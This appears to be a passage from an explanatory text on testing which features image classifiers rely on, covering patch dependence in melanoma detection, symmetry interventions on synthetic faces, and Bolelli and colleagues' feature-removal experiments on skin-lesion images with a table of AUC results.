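The ResNet18 trained with patches ended up classifying the melanomas as harmless on average. The conditional dependence tests had detected a dependence on patches in 22 of 23 outputs, but they couldn't measure how strong it was. This experiment shows that the effect can be large enough to make a network miss a cancer, although it used different networks and only ten melanomas.

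Symmetry is easier to isolate in faces than in skin lesions. Büchner and colleagues used a three-dimensional face model to generate 200 artificial people, then reduced the movement of the left half of each face in ten steps while keeping identity, lighting and camera angle the same. For all 17 networks and six expressions, the score for the intended expression fell on average as the face became less symmetric. The largest drop was 3.7 percentage points per step, for surprise, and the smallest was 0.02 points, for fear.

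This agrees with their conditional tests on real photographs, where symmetry passed in 33 of 34 cases. In those tests, the networks could have been responding to the camera, because the researchers photographed the patients with facial paralysis and the healthy volunteers with different camera systems. The intervention avoids this problem, but its artificial faces look unlike the photographs the networks learned from, so the size of the effect may differ for real people. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, their results are more convincing together than separately.

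In the one case that did not pass, a network's happiness score did not seem to depend on whether the person had facial paralysis. The intervention still changed that score by 2 percentage points per step.

### Removing features from skin-lesion images

Bolelli, Lumetti and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the ABCDE Rule in Convolutional Neural Networks*, removed features from a whole dataset of about 58,000 skin-lesion images. In this version of the dermatologists' rule, D stands for diameter and E for evolution over time, which a single photograph can't show. The researchers removed the other four features separately:

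- To remove asymmetry, they mirrored one quarter of the image onto the other three.
- They covered the border with a thick black line.
- They converted the colours to shades of grey. In a more extreme version, they kept only the lesion's silhouette.
- To remove differences in diameter, they cropped or extended each image so that the lesion filled 80% of it.

They then trained two network designs on each altered dataset and tested them on new images with the same alteration. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen melanoma higher than a randomly chosen lesion of another type. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

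| Images | EfficientNet-B3 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.967 | 0.957 |
| Asymmetry removed | 0.945 | 0.919 |
| Border hidden | 0.961 | 0.946 |
| Shades of grey | 0.956 | 0.942 |
| Same diameter | 0.972 | 0.955 |
| Silhouette only | 0.802 | 0.850 |

Removing any one of the four features made little difference. But because the researchers trained new networks each time, this shows only that a network can manage without the feature. The original network might rely heavily on colour even if a network trained without it learns to use the border instead. Testing the original network on the altered images would be more relevant, but its accuracy might fall just because it had never seen a mole with a thick black outline.

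The alterations may also remove too much or too little. Removing asymmetry caused the largest drop among the four features, but mirroring one quarter of the image discards the other three quarters, so the drop may come from the lost detail rather than the lost asymmetry. The black line still follows the rough shape of the border, so the small drop may understate the border's importance.

Lesion diameter is related to the diagnosis, but the networks didn't need it. Bolelli and colleagues found that the share of the image a lesion covers, used alone as a melanoma score, has an AUC of 0.72. But making all the lesions the same size changed the networks' AUC by at most about 0.005. The original networks may still use size. One could test this by zooming in on each lesion in small steps and recording how those networks' outputs change.
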